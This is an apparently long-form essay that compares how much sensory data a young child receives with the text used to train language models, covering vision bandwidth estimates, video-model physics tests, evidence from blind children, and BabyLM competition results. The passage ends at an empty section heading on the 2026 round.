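This definition is also the main target of criticism. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has an interest in high rates, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 groups of joints with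 ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second, and each position takes log₂10, or 3.3 bits. This overstates the information, because a knee's position largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. Still, keeping one's balance may well take more than ten bits per second, and people do it even while typing.

Comparing people with AI requires an estimate of how much people can learn, not only how much they can do at once. Zheng and Meister extend their estimate to learning. They calculate that a person who took in information at these rates day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than four gigabytes. They address the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously from everything it sees by citing an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where the orientations of edges spanned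 40 degrees instead of 180, but describing that change takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

This example is too narrow to settle the question. The kittens' brains adjusted to one general property of what they saw, while a toddler learns to recognise hundreds of particular faces, objects, rooms and ways of moving. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning at a higher rate is possible in principle, but they know of no convincing account of it. Nobody has measured how many bits a baby learns from watching a cup fall, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since the baby has no task with a correct answer.

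A child also could not manage with a stream of only ten bits per second, because the brain needs access to a much larger stream to select the right ten bits. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that the ten bits a person needs can change from moment to moment. A driver's eyes, for example, move between the mirrors and the speedometer, and each look serves a different task.

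### One childhood under different assumptions

The table applies each rate to the same child, who has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four. It also includes compressed video as a substitute for what the eyes see. A high-definition film streams at about five million bits per second (Zimmer, 2024). Lower-quality video needs about one million.

| Assumption | Bits per second | Total by age four | What the rate measures |
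|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per fibre (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | Close to the most the optic nerves could carry |
| Koch and colleagues' rate, scaled to two human eyes | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Signals in response to natural scenes, cell by cell |
| 1 byte per fibre (LeCun, 2026) | 16 million | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | A round version of the same |
| High-definition video | 5 million | 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes | A sharp picture on a screen |
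| Ordinary compressed video | 1 million | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | An acceptable picture on a screen |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes | Signals after further reduction in the brain |
| Human behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes | Information a person uses in a task |

The largest total is 16 million times the smallest, although every row describes the same four years, because the rows measure different things. Each could arguably be called "the data". The optic nerve figure is the right one for what was available to the child's brain. But a child hardly learns from a nerve signal that the brain immediately discards, which is a reason to prefer a figure from a later stage of processing. Counting only what affects behaviour leaves out too much, because a child may remember an event for months before acting on it.

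The choice of row also determines how the amount of sensory data compares with the amount of language. By the age of four, the average child in the Denver recordings has heard about 18 million words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 11 megabytes of information. LeCun's 2026 estimate for vision is ten million times as much. If the child takes in only ten bits per second through all the senses, the words would make up about a sixth of the total, provided the child attended to all of them.

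One can also calculate how fast data would have to reach a child to match the amount of text used to train a model. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) does this for an early version of Meta's Llama with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was trained on 22.4 trillion bits of text. A child who has one experience per second, twelve hours a day for three years, has about 47 million experiences, so each would have to contain 474,000 bits to match that total. Even ordinary compressed video exceeds that rate. Matching 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each over LeCun's 16,000 hours would require 12.5 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues' rate for two eyes is slightly higher, while high-definition video is well below it.

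### Compressing the text as well

A file's size depends on how efficiently it is stored, so a fair comparison should treat text and vision alike. Text can be compressed because it is partly predictable. A program that predicts the next character well can save space by using short codes for likely characters and longer codes for unlikely ones. Shannon estimated that English contains about one bit of information per character, while computers normally use eight bits to store each one. Good compression could therefore make plain English text about eight times smaller without losing any information.

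At five characters per word and three quarters of a word per token, a token has 3.75 characters on average.

| How one counts the text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per token | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Three bytes per token | 3 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| One byte per character | 3.8 × 10¹³ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Compressed to one bit per character | 4.7 × 10¹² bytes | 1.4 × 10¹³ bytes |

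The top three rows measure storage, and it makes little difference which of them LeCun uses. The bottom row estimates information in Shannon's sense. This estimate is rough for a real training set, because Shannon studied ordinary English prose and training sets also include computer code and text in many other languages.

LeCun's 2026 comparison mixes the two kinds of measurement. Three bytes per token is a storage size that includes the text's redundancy, while one byte per fibre agrees with Koch and colleagues' measurement, which excludes noise and the predictable part of each cell's firing. Removing the redundancy from the text as well shrinks 30 trillion tokens to 1.4 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child receives about eight times as much data as the text contains, rather than roughly the same amount. This correction strengthens LeCun's argument, but the overlap between neighbouring cells and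 between the two eyes weakens it. The ratio with all redundancy removed is unknown because nobody has estimated that overlap for a human child.

Video compression suggests that the overlap is large. Uncompressed high-definition video, at 30 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, so a compressed stream of five million bits per second is 300 times smaller. Compression software mainly stores how each frame differs from the ones around it, since a wall or a sofa hardly changes from one frame to the next. A childhood of compressed high-definition video is 2.6 times as large as 30 trillion tokens of compressed text, and a childhood of compressed ordinary video is half as large as that text.

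The size of a video file is only an approximate measure of the information in it. Compression software discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, whereas the estimate for text preserves every letter. But the software looks for repetition only across short stretches of film. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, and software that reused data from earlier days could store four years of those mornings in much less space.

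Even the size of perfectly compressed sensory data would not measure how much there was to learn from it. Shannon's measure of information includes whatever is hard to predict, whether or not it matters to anyone. Static on an old television is almost impossible to compress, so an hour of it takes up more space than an hour of video of a parent building a tower of blocks, even though a child learns more from watching the parent.

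## Does the volume of sensory data explain what a child understands?

Most of what a child's eyes send to the brain is nearly the same as what they sent a moment before, so a byte count includes a lot of data that contains nothing new. LeCun accepts that the data is redundant but thinks this helps his case. In the post that Le summarised, LeCun called redundancy "precisely what you need" for self-supervised learning. The Next Web reported that in Paris in 2026 he described a child's visual data as redundant but dense with information about how the world works.

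### When predictable data teaches something

A toy example shows when he is right. A learner has to predict each next frame in three films of a dot on a row of ten numbered squares.

- In the still film, the dot stays where it is: 4, 4, 4, 4.
- In the bouncing film, it moves one square per frame and turns round at the ends: 7, 8, 9, 10, 9, 8.
- In the random film, it jumps anywhere: 7, 2, 2, 9.

Each frame of the random film carries log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, so a thousand frames carry about 3,300 bits, and a learner cannot reduce that by studying them. The other two films are almost completely redundant, because once the learner knows the rule, the starting square and the direction, every later frame adds zero bits.

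Shannon's measure hardly distinguishes the still film from the bouncing one, but a learner can learn very different things from them. Copying the last frame predicts the still film perfectly but is always wrong for the bouncing film. A dot on square 4 could be heading for 3 or 5, so the learner has to work out its direction and discover where the row ends. If a screen covers squares 6 and 7, the learner must also keep track of the dot while it is hidden, which is a simple version of what psychologists call object permanence.

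If the bouncing dot rests on each square for a hundred frames, the film becomes a hundred times longer, and copying the last frame is right 99 percent of the time. A learner that only minimizes its average error gains little from working out how the dot moves, although that is all there is to learn. Much of a child's day resembles this slowed-down film.

Engineers ran into the same problem when they trained models to fill in hidden parts of pictures and video. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) points out that a model can often restore a missing patch of a photograph from the patches around it, with little understanding of what the photograph shows. A missing word is harder to guess from its neighbours without knowing what the sentence means. In video, a model can copy the missing patch from the frame before or after. *VideoMAE* (2022) prevents this by hiding the same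 part of the picture in every frame of a clip.

Hiding much more of the data also helps. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) cut each short video clip into 1,568 blocks and showed the model only 156 of them. Hiding 90 percent worked best, better than hiding 50 or 75 percent, even though the model received less data. For photographs, the best share was 75 percent. BERT, an early language model, hid only 15 percent of its text, but its developers chose that setting, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues did not measure whether it was the best one. After this training, the video model recognised human actions with 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for the same network without it.

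These experiments support LeCun's reply. Redundancy lets a model learn from video without labels, as long as the task is too hard to solve by copying. The experiments also show that a video's size is a poor measure of its content, since the model learned best when the researchers withheld nine tenths of the video.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that fits the dot films better than Shannon's in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They define it using the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The size of the model is the epiplexity, and the unpredictable remainder is counted separately as randomness. The still film and the random film both score close to zero, the first because its rule is trivial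 and the second because it has no rule. The bouncing film scores higher. Among real data, Finzi and colleagues put smooth colour gradients in the same class as the still film, and photographs with shuffled pixels in the same class as the random one.

Their measure doesn't always favour sensory data. They use it to help explain why pretraining on text transfers to a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images. A high score doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task, so text could score well and still teach little about falling cups. But if learnable structure is what matters, LeCun's defence of redundancy removes the reason for counting bytes, because two data sets of 10¹⁴ bytes each could differ greatly in how much they teach.

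### More video than any child has seen

If children understood the physical world because of how much they had seen, a machine could catch up by watching more video. LeCun's comparison with YouTube uploads shows that there is enough video for that.

In *V-JEPA 2*, LeCun's former team at Meta (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, more than sixty times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. Even at the low data rate of ordinary compressed video, a million hours come to 4.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, four times LeCun's current total for the child.

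The model probably did not process all of it. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) found that one public version had received about 405 million training samples. If each sample lasted two seconds, as they assume for their own model, the total would be about 225,000 hours. About a quarter of the samples were still images, but the rest would still amount to more than ten times as many hours of video as the child has been awake.

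V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-authored, is a version of his joint embedding architecture that learns by predicting the hidden parts of a video clip. The model is good at recognising what is happening in a video. It identified the movement in short clips of people handling objects 77.3 percent of the time. Its five best guesses at a cook's next action included the right one about 40 percent of the time, a clear improvement on earlier systems. But more training data helped only a little. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos and images raised the average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point, less than the gain from using a larger network.

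Recognising actions is a different skill from knowing what objects can and can't do. Researchers test the second skill with a method from infant psychology called violation of expectation. A psychologist shows a baby two similar scenes, one physically impossible, and measures how long the baby looks at each. A longer look at the impossible scene suggests that the baby expected something else. For a video model, researchers measure how far its prediction is from what happens next in each clip, and call this error the model's surprise. The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible clip.

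*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the first V-JEPA model on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes that include impossible events, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip 98 percent of the time, while untrained networks scored about 50 percent. On two other tests it scored 66 and 62 percent. It did well at judging whether objects continue to exist, but no better than an untrained network at judging collisions.

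A version trained on only 128 hours of video, less than two weeks of a toddler's waking life, still beat chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that a learner needs no built-in knowledge of objects. That supports LeCun's view that watching is enough, but the result is poor evidence that a learner needs to watch an enormous amount.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from an overlapping group of researchers, produced much lower scores. It uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either bounces off course or carries straight on. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't pass by preferring one motion. Adults judged 96 percent of the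 clips correctly. V-JEPA 2 scored below 58 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) then compared V-JEPA models trained on very different amounts of video, including one trained on footage from cameras worn by small children. The table combines its results with those of Bordes and colleagues.

| Training video | Hours in the training set | Score on IntPhys 2 |
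|---|---|---|
| Online tutorials | 128 | 54% (Su and colleagues) |
| Children's head cameras | 472 | 50% (Su and colleagues) |
| Web video, V-JEPA | about 135,000 | 54% (Bordes and colleagues) |
| Web video and images, V-JEPA 2 | about 1.7 million | 52% (Su and colleagues), 58% (Bordes and colleagues) |

The largest training set has more than 13,000 times as many hours as the smallest, yet the scores barely differ. The two scores for V-JEPA 2 differ partly because Bordes and colleagues tried many settings for each model and reported the best run. The networks also differ in size, so the table does not isolate the effect of data quantity. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models fall short of children because they have had too little visual data.

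Newer models have improved on these scores only modestly. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracy of about 55 to 68 percent on IntPhys 2, using classifiers trained to read the answer from the internal states of several video models. This is an easier test than one based on the models' own prediction errors.

### What the prediction errors respond to

LeCun told his Paris audience that his new company's video models can already spot impossible events on screen. Such models do respond to impossible events in simple settings. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for instance, reports larger errors when an object in a simulated world suddenly jumps to another place. But two studies from November 2026 suggest that something other than broken physics often causes the errors.

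In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed the video model V-JEPA 2 simulated clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either fell past the height of the platform or stopped there, which is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap. The model's average prediction error was larger when the ball stopped, in both settings. Over the gap, this looked like an understanding of gravity, but on the platform it meant that the error was larger for a ball coming to rest than for one falling straight through. A single error cut-off for impossible events wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the normal clips.

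Xu and Cai marked the patches of the picture where each impossible event became visible, then compared the error in those patches with the error across the whole scene. For one model, the two measures gave different answers about which clip was impossible in 29 percent of pairs. In some of these pairs, the model passed because of errors elsewhere in the picture. In others, it reacted to the right patches but failed when the researchers averaged the error over the whole scene. The overall score can therefore understate or overstate a model's sensitivity to impossible events.

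*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates video generators without measuring prediction errors. It gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting a few millimetres short of its tipping point at a table's edge and the same box a few millimetres past it. The models had to produce a video of what happened next for each picture, and passed a pair only if both videos showed the right outcome. Random guessing would pass 25 percent of the pairs. The best model passed 18.3 percent, because the generators usually produced the same outcome for both pictures.

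A vision-language model, which takes in the picture but answers in words, passed 87.3 percent of the pairs based on real scenes, so the pictures contained enough information to predict the outcome. The best video generator passed 31.3 percent of the same pairs. Drawing the outcome was a smaller problem than predicting it, since the best generator passed 73.7 percent of all pairs when the prompt stated what would happen.

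LeCun could fairly answer that most such generators are built to produce pixels, which he has long said is the wrong goal, and that Luo and colleagues did not test his architecture. He could also add that the vision-language model learned from images as well as text, so its success does not support training on text alone. Still, a system of the kind he has dismissed as a hack did much better than models designed mainly for video, which is awkward for his position.

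Internet video also differs from what a child experiences. It consists largely of edited clips that other people filmed, and V-JEPA 2 learned from pieces of 16 to 64 frames, too short to follow a toy that is put in a cupboard until after lunch. The head-camera recordings are closer to what children see, but they amount to only 472 hours, or 3 percent of a four-year-old's waking life, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a child receives much more. No one has yet trained a model on everything a child sees. A better learning method or a better kind of video might close the gap with children, but either would point to an explanation other than the amount of data.

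### Growing up without sight

Children born blind provide a test of the argument because they receive almost none of the data in LeCun's total. If that data were the main source of a child's understanding, blind children should have great difficulty learning what words mean and how objects behave.

*Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes how Thomas Cutsforth argued in 1951 that blind children use words such as colour terms without any experience behind them, and that this habit damages their thinking. He had asked blind children to name the attributes of various objects, and those blind from birth gave visual attributes in 48 percent of their answers. Later studies weakened his case. In one word-association test, for example, blind and sighted children gave similar responses.

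Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman offered a different account of such words in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. They studied a few blind children, including a girl called Kelli, whom they studied in particular detail. When they asked blindfolded, sighted three-year-olds to "look up", the children tilted their heads back. Kelli kept her head still and reached upwards. If an adult asked her to touch an object, she might just tap it, but if asked to look at it, she explored it with her hands. She had given "look" a meaning that suited the way she found things out.

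Blindness does seem to slow early vocabulary growth. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson collected checklists in which parents of blind toddlers marked the words their children said. On average, the children were about half a year behind sighted children, though this varied a lot, and they knew much the same kinds of words. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, 36 of these children had an average age of 32 months, while sighted children with vocabularies of the same size averaged 24 months. The paper's statistical comparison puts the age difference at 4.8 months. Part of the gap in the raw averages comes from the checklist, which has norms only for sighted children up to 30 months, while the oldest blind child was almost five.

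A delay of several months suggests that seeing what people are talking about helps children learn words, but the delay is far smaller than one would expect from losing all of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes.

Blind adults also know a surprising amount about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people on everything except colour. The two groups also differed in smaller ways. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

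Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about appearance more by inference than by remembering descriptions. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird, for instance, can work out that it has feathers and wings without hearing anyone describe it. The weak result for colour supports this conclusion, because colour is easy to put into words. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should know that elephants are grey better than they know an elephant's shape.

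Other studies also find that blind and sighted people broadly agree but differ on some topics. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports an experiment in which blind and sighted people acted out words in silent gestures and listed the features of things. The two groups shared much of their knowledge and differed most about animals, which people rarely handle. For objects that people handle, they used gestures about equally often. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two kinds of place are, but that the brains of people born blind still have areas specialised for living things.

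Sight supplies details that are hard to get any other way, but blind people manage well without it in most other respects. This weakens an argument based on the amount of visual data. Evidence from blind people is less informative about text-only models, because a blind child has a body, handles objects and talks with people who can see.

### How much the other senses carry

LeCun answers that touch makes up for the missing data, which is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls size and shape "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them through touch and movement. A child can feel that a block is solid and that it drops when she lets go, and she can hear it land. Colour can't be remapped this way, which fits what Kim and colleagues found.

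Estimates differ on how much of a blind child's missing visual data touch and hearing could replace. On the podcast, LeCun put the bandwidth of touch close to that of sight, which would leave a blind child with about half of a sighted child's data. The only detailed estimate among popular discussions is much lower. It comes from a forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, which counts the sensory cells that first register a signal. The post gives 162.5 megabytes per second for sight, 5 for touch and 0.18 for hearing, so touch and hearing together come to about 3 percent of sight. The figure for touch should be 4, since the post assumes four million receptors at eight bits per second each. Readers replied that the nerves pass on only a small part of what these cells detect.

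Counting nerve fibres, as LeCun does for the eyes, avoids that problem. Each ear's auditory nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres, and somewhat over 200,000 fibres serve touch across the skin. At LeCun's rate of one byte per fibre per second, the ears and skin together carry less than 0.3 megabytes per second, compared with 2 megabytes for the eyes. Over 16,000 waking hours, that adds up to about 1.7 × 10¹³ bytes.

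This estimate is crude because it leaves out signals from muscles and joints and assumes that fibres in the ear and skin carry as much data as those in the eye, which may not be true. Even if the rate for hearing were ten times higher, the non-visual total would be less than half the visual one. On these figures, a blind four-year-old has received less data than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text in LeCun's comparison, perhaps a fifth as much. The claim that a four-year-old has taken in more data than a language model would then be false for blind children, yet they understand the physical world far better than so little data would suggest.

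The part of LeCun's argument about the kind of data still holds. A few hours of stacking and dropping blocks could teach more about solidity and weight than a much larger amount of data gathered without touching anything.

### Watching and acting

Many researchers think that children learn so well because they act on the world, and that the amount of data they receive matters less. Su and colleagues lean toward this view after disappointing results with head-camera video, which shows what a child saw but not what the child was trying to do. They suggest that children may learn physics by matching their own movements to the changes they see.

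Acting helps a learner tell causes from coincidences. A baby who only watches may notice that cups tend to fall when her brother is at the table, but can't easily tell whether his elbow or the table's slope is the cause. She can find out quickly by pushing the cup herself, then pushing it more gently, then pushing a spoon. Acting also lets her choose what to find out next. In an experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, which Luo and colleagues cite, infants explored a toy after seeing it do something apparently impossible. They tended to bang it if it had seemed to pass through a wall, and to drop it if it had seemed to float.

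The classic experiment on this question gave pairs of kittens almost the same amount of visual data. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised the kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same striped walls. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop, but the kittens that had ridden in the basket did neither.

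The passive kittens had received nearly the same visual data as the active ones but could do much less with it. But the skill they lacked was guiding their movements by sight, which is different from knowing how objects behave. They also caught up within days once they could move freely, so they may have learned a good deal in the basket that they couldn't yet use.

Robots offer a similar comparison. After V-JEPA 2 had learned from its million hours of video, Assran and colleagues trained an additional network on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This network predicts how the scene will change if the arm makes a particular movement. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal and chooses the movements that it predicts would bring the scene closer to that picture. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects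 this way, although none of the training data came from those laboratories.

The model could not predict the effects of an arm's movements from video alone. It learned to do so from 62 hours of data about actions, less than 0.01 percent of the hours of video. That was enough only because the network could build on what V-JEPA 2 had already learned by watching. The experience was also second-hand, since the recordings came from a public collection and the system never decided what to try. Data about actions also does not guarantee an understanding of physics. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take actions into account and found that the wrong action increased their errors, but so did a change of colour that made no physical difference.

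Infants' development also limits how much acting on objects can explain. Luo and colleagues note that babies only a few months old look longer when a box that should topple stays up. At that age they can't crawl and have barely begun to reach for things, so they can hardly have learned to expect the fall by stacking boxes. They may have learned it from watching, perhaps helped by simpler actions such as moving their eyes and heads, or evolution may have prepared them for it. Either way, they have been awake for only a small fraction of the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation.

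## What can a language model learn from 100 million words?

Much of the research on models trained on about as many words as a child encounters comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023 and limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The resulting models learn a good deal of English grammar, but they do little better than guessing on questions about ordinary objects, places and events.

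### The rules and the corpus

BabyLM's organisers want to find pretraining methods that a university can afford to study, and to build models that help explain how people learn language. At the average Denver rate, a child would need more than 21 years to hear 100 million words, and a little over two years to hear 10 million. At Frank's upper estimate, hearing 100 million words would take about eight years, and hearing 10 million would take about ten months.

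Entrants can train on the organisers' collection of text or put together their own within the limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists what the 100-million-word collection contains.

| Source | Words | Type of text |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 29 million | Conversations with children |
| Project Gutenberg | 26 million | Children's stories |
| OpenSubtitles | 20 million | Film subtitles |
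| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million | Encyclopedia articles in plain English |
| British National Corpus | 8 million | Conversations |
| Switchboard | 1 million | Telephone conversations |

Child-directed speech comes only from CHILDES, so it makes up at most 29 percent of the collection. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that CHILDES also includes much of what the children said, which lowers the share further. The organisers could not easily raise it, because they already use nearly all the English in CHILDES. Speech of all kinds makes up 58 percent of the collection if subtitles are counted, though many of these are scripted.

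### How the tests work

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Bazin and colleagues illustrate the format with "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 percent. The pairs cover twelve areas of grammar, including agreement between subject and verb, the use of words such as "himself", and the limits on how English forms questions.

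The human score for comparison comes from 20 paid participants who each judged 335 pairs. Individually, they agreed with the expected answer nearly 90 percent of the time, and their pooled judgments did so 96 percent of the time.

EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests whether a model can use a description of a situation to judge what else is true. An item on the EWoK pattern might have these two contexts:

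- The chair is in front of Ben. Ben turns left.
- The chair is in front of Ben. Ben turns right.

The test sentence, "The chair is now on Ben's right", is true only after the first context. The model passes if it assigns the sentence a higher probability after that context than after the second. Word frequency alone isn't enough to pass, because the sentence is the same both times and the contexts differ by a single word. As before, guessing scores 50 percent.

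The model gets no further training for BLiMP and EWoK. The organisers also use seven tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests. For these, entrants first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of each task. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the seven, which include BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. In others, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether one follows from the other.

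Fine-tuning shows whether pretraining has given the model a useful basis for learning something else. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because the model may learn much of what it needs from the task's labelled examples. There can be up to 10,000 of these, more than any child gets for a task such as spotting paraphrases.

### The rounds of 2023 and 2024

The winners of the first round used versions of LTG-BERT, a network designed for small amounts of text. The best known is ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel. Each of its layers receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all the layers below it. The model scored 85 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 80 percent after 10 million.

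The organisers compared the entries with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, or about 15,000 times as many words as the competition allowed. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The result is striking for grammar but a poor guide to overall ability. BERT-type networks can look at the words on both sides of a gap, which helps them on BLiMP, while Llama 2 reads from left to right. Llama 2 can also write an essay or a computer program, whereas an ordinary BERT-type model isn't built to generate text.

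GPT-BERT, also by Charpentier and Samuel, won the second round. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with improved text collections and the same word limit, but still no limit on how many times a model could go through the text. Entrants who used more computing power tended to score higher, partly because they could make more passes over the data. The ranking was meant to reward sample efficiency, but it also depended on how much computing entrants could pay for.

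GPT-BERT scored 86 percent on BLiMP with 100 million words, the highest figure among the models Bazin and colleagues reviewed. Only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM collection, and the rest came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. Child-directed speech made up about 10 percent.

### How GPT-BERT combines two kinds of prediction

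GPT-type models predict the next token, as chatbots do, while BERT-type models fill in blanks. Given "The cup fell off the ____ and broke", a BERT-type model has to predict "table" from the words on both sides.

Each method has an advantage when text is scarce. The GPT method has the model predict every token, while the BERT method has it predict only the blanks, usually 15 to 30 percent of the tokens. But the BERT method provides more context for each prediction, and it can move the blanks each time the model goes through the text, so the model has new predictions to make from the same sentence.

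The two methods normally don't fit into one network because they produce their answers at different positions. A GPT-type model predicts "broke" at the position of the previous word, "and", while a BERT-type model produces its answer at the position of the blank. Charpentier and Samuel moved the BERT-type answer one position to the left, so that the network predicts "table" at the position of "the". One network can then do both jobs with the same internal numbers, and only the words it has access to change between exercises.

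The organisers later trained three versions of GPT-BERT, in which GPT-type prediction made up fifteen sixteenths, half and one sixteenth of the training. The rest was filling in blanks. With 100 million words, the half-and-half version averaged 62.7 on the competition's language tasks when it could use the text on both sides of a gap, and 60.1 when it read only from left to right. The version trained almost entirely on blanks averaged 63.0 with both sides visible and 57.8 reading left to right. An ordinary GPT-2 model trained on the same text averaged 55.4, but GPT-BERT also has a different internal design, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the combined training.

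### A limit of ten passes in 2025

In the third round, the organisers capped the total text a model could process, counting repeats, at 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one. This was enough for ten passes over the largest collection each track allowed. They reasoned that children don't relive the same experience dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favoured groups with more computers.

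The organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for human-likeness, which they measured with tests that compare a model's behaviour with people's. The table shows the text-track winners alongside the organisers' own versions of earlier models. Human-likeness scores are mostly correlations, so they are much lower than the task scores.

| Model | Words | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
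|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, half-and-half (earlier winner) | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 | **43.5** |
| Simple Diffusion (won language tasks) | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| CLASS-IT (won human-likeness) | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly GPT-type (earlier winner) | 10 million | 56.1 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (won language tasks) | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 | 33.3 |
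| MoEP (won human-likeness) | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 | **42.3** |

No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's overall score. An online abstract of *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* states that entries in this track outperformed earlier winners, but the scores in the paper contradict this. Scores did improve in the 10-million-word track, both in the overall average and on the language tasks.

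Most of the winners changed the training method or the network. Simple Diffusion learns to restore text with anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them missing. AMLM-Hard-Decay tracks which tokens the model predicts poorly and hides those more often, so less of the training is spent on easy ones. MoEP sends different tokens through different parts of the network. CLASS-IT adds a stage of training on instructions and answers. With the cap in place, computing power had no strong relationship with scores in either text track.

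GPT-BERT, the previous winner, also scored lower under the stricter rules. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that when the organisers retrained GPT-BERT on their own text with ten passes, it scored about 79 percent on BLiMP with 100 million words, compared with 86 percent for the original. With 10 million words, the score fell from 81 to about 72 percent. The original had used different text as well as unlimited passes, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from repetition.

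### Why easy-to-hard ordering keeps disappointing

In 2025, as in earlier rounds, the most popular idea was curriculum learning, which means training the model on easy text before hard text. The rationale is that parents speak more simply to a one-year-old than to a five-year-old. Entrants have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply clauses are nested, but none of these schemes has brought consistent gains.

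One probable reason is that what is easy for a person isn't necessarily easy for a model. A toddler struggles with long sentences because of a short memory, while even a small language model can look back over hundreds of tokens. Ordering the training examples works better when the order is based on the model's own behaviour. Some researchers improved results by measuring how strongly each example changed the model's predictions, and others by choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the benefit to grouping similar examples together, whether or not the sequence ran from easy to hard.

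The effect also depends on the model's size. Some studies at the 2025 workshop found that models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from starting with simplified text, whereas larger ones did better when simplified and original text alternated. A curriculum can help in some cases, but it does not explain why children need so few words.

### What the 2026 round produced

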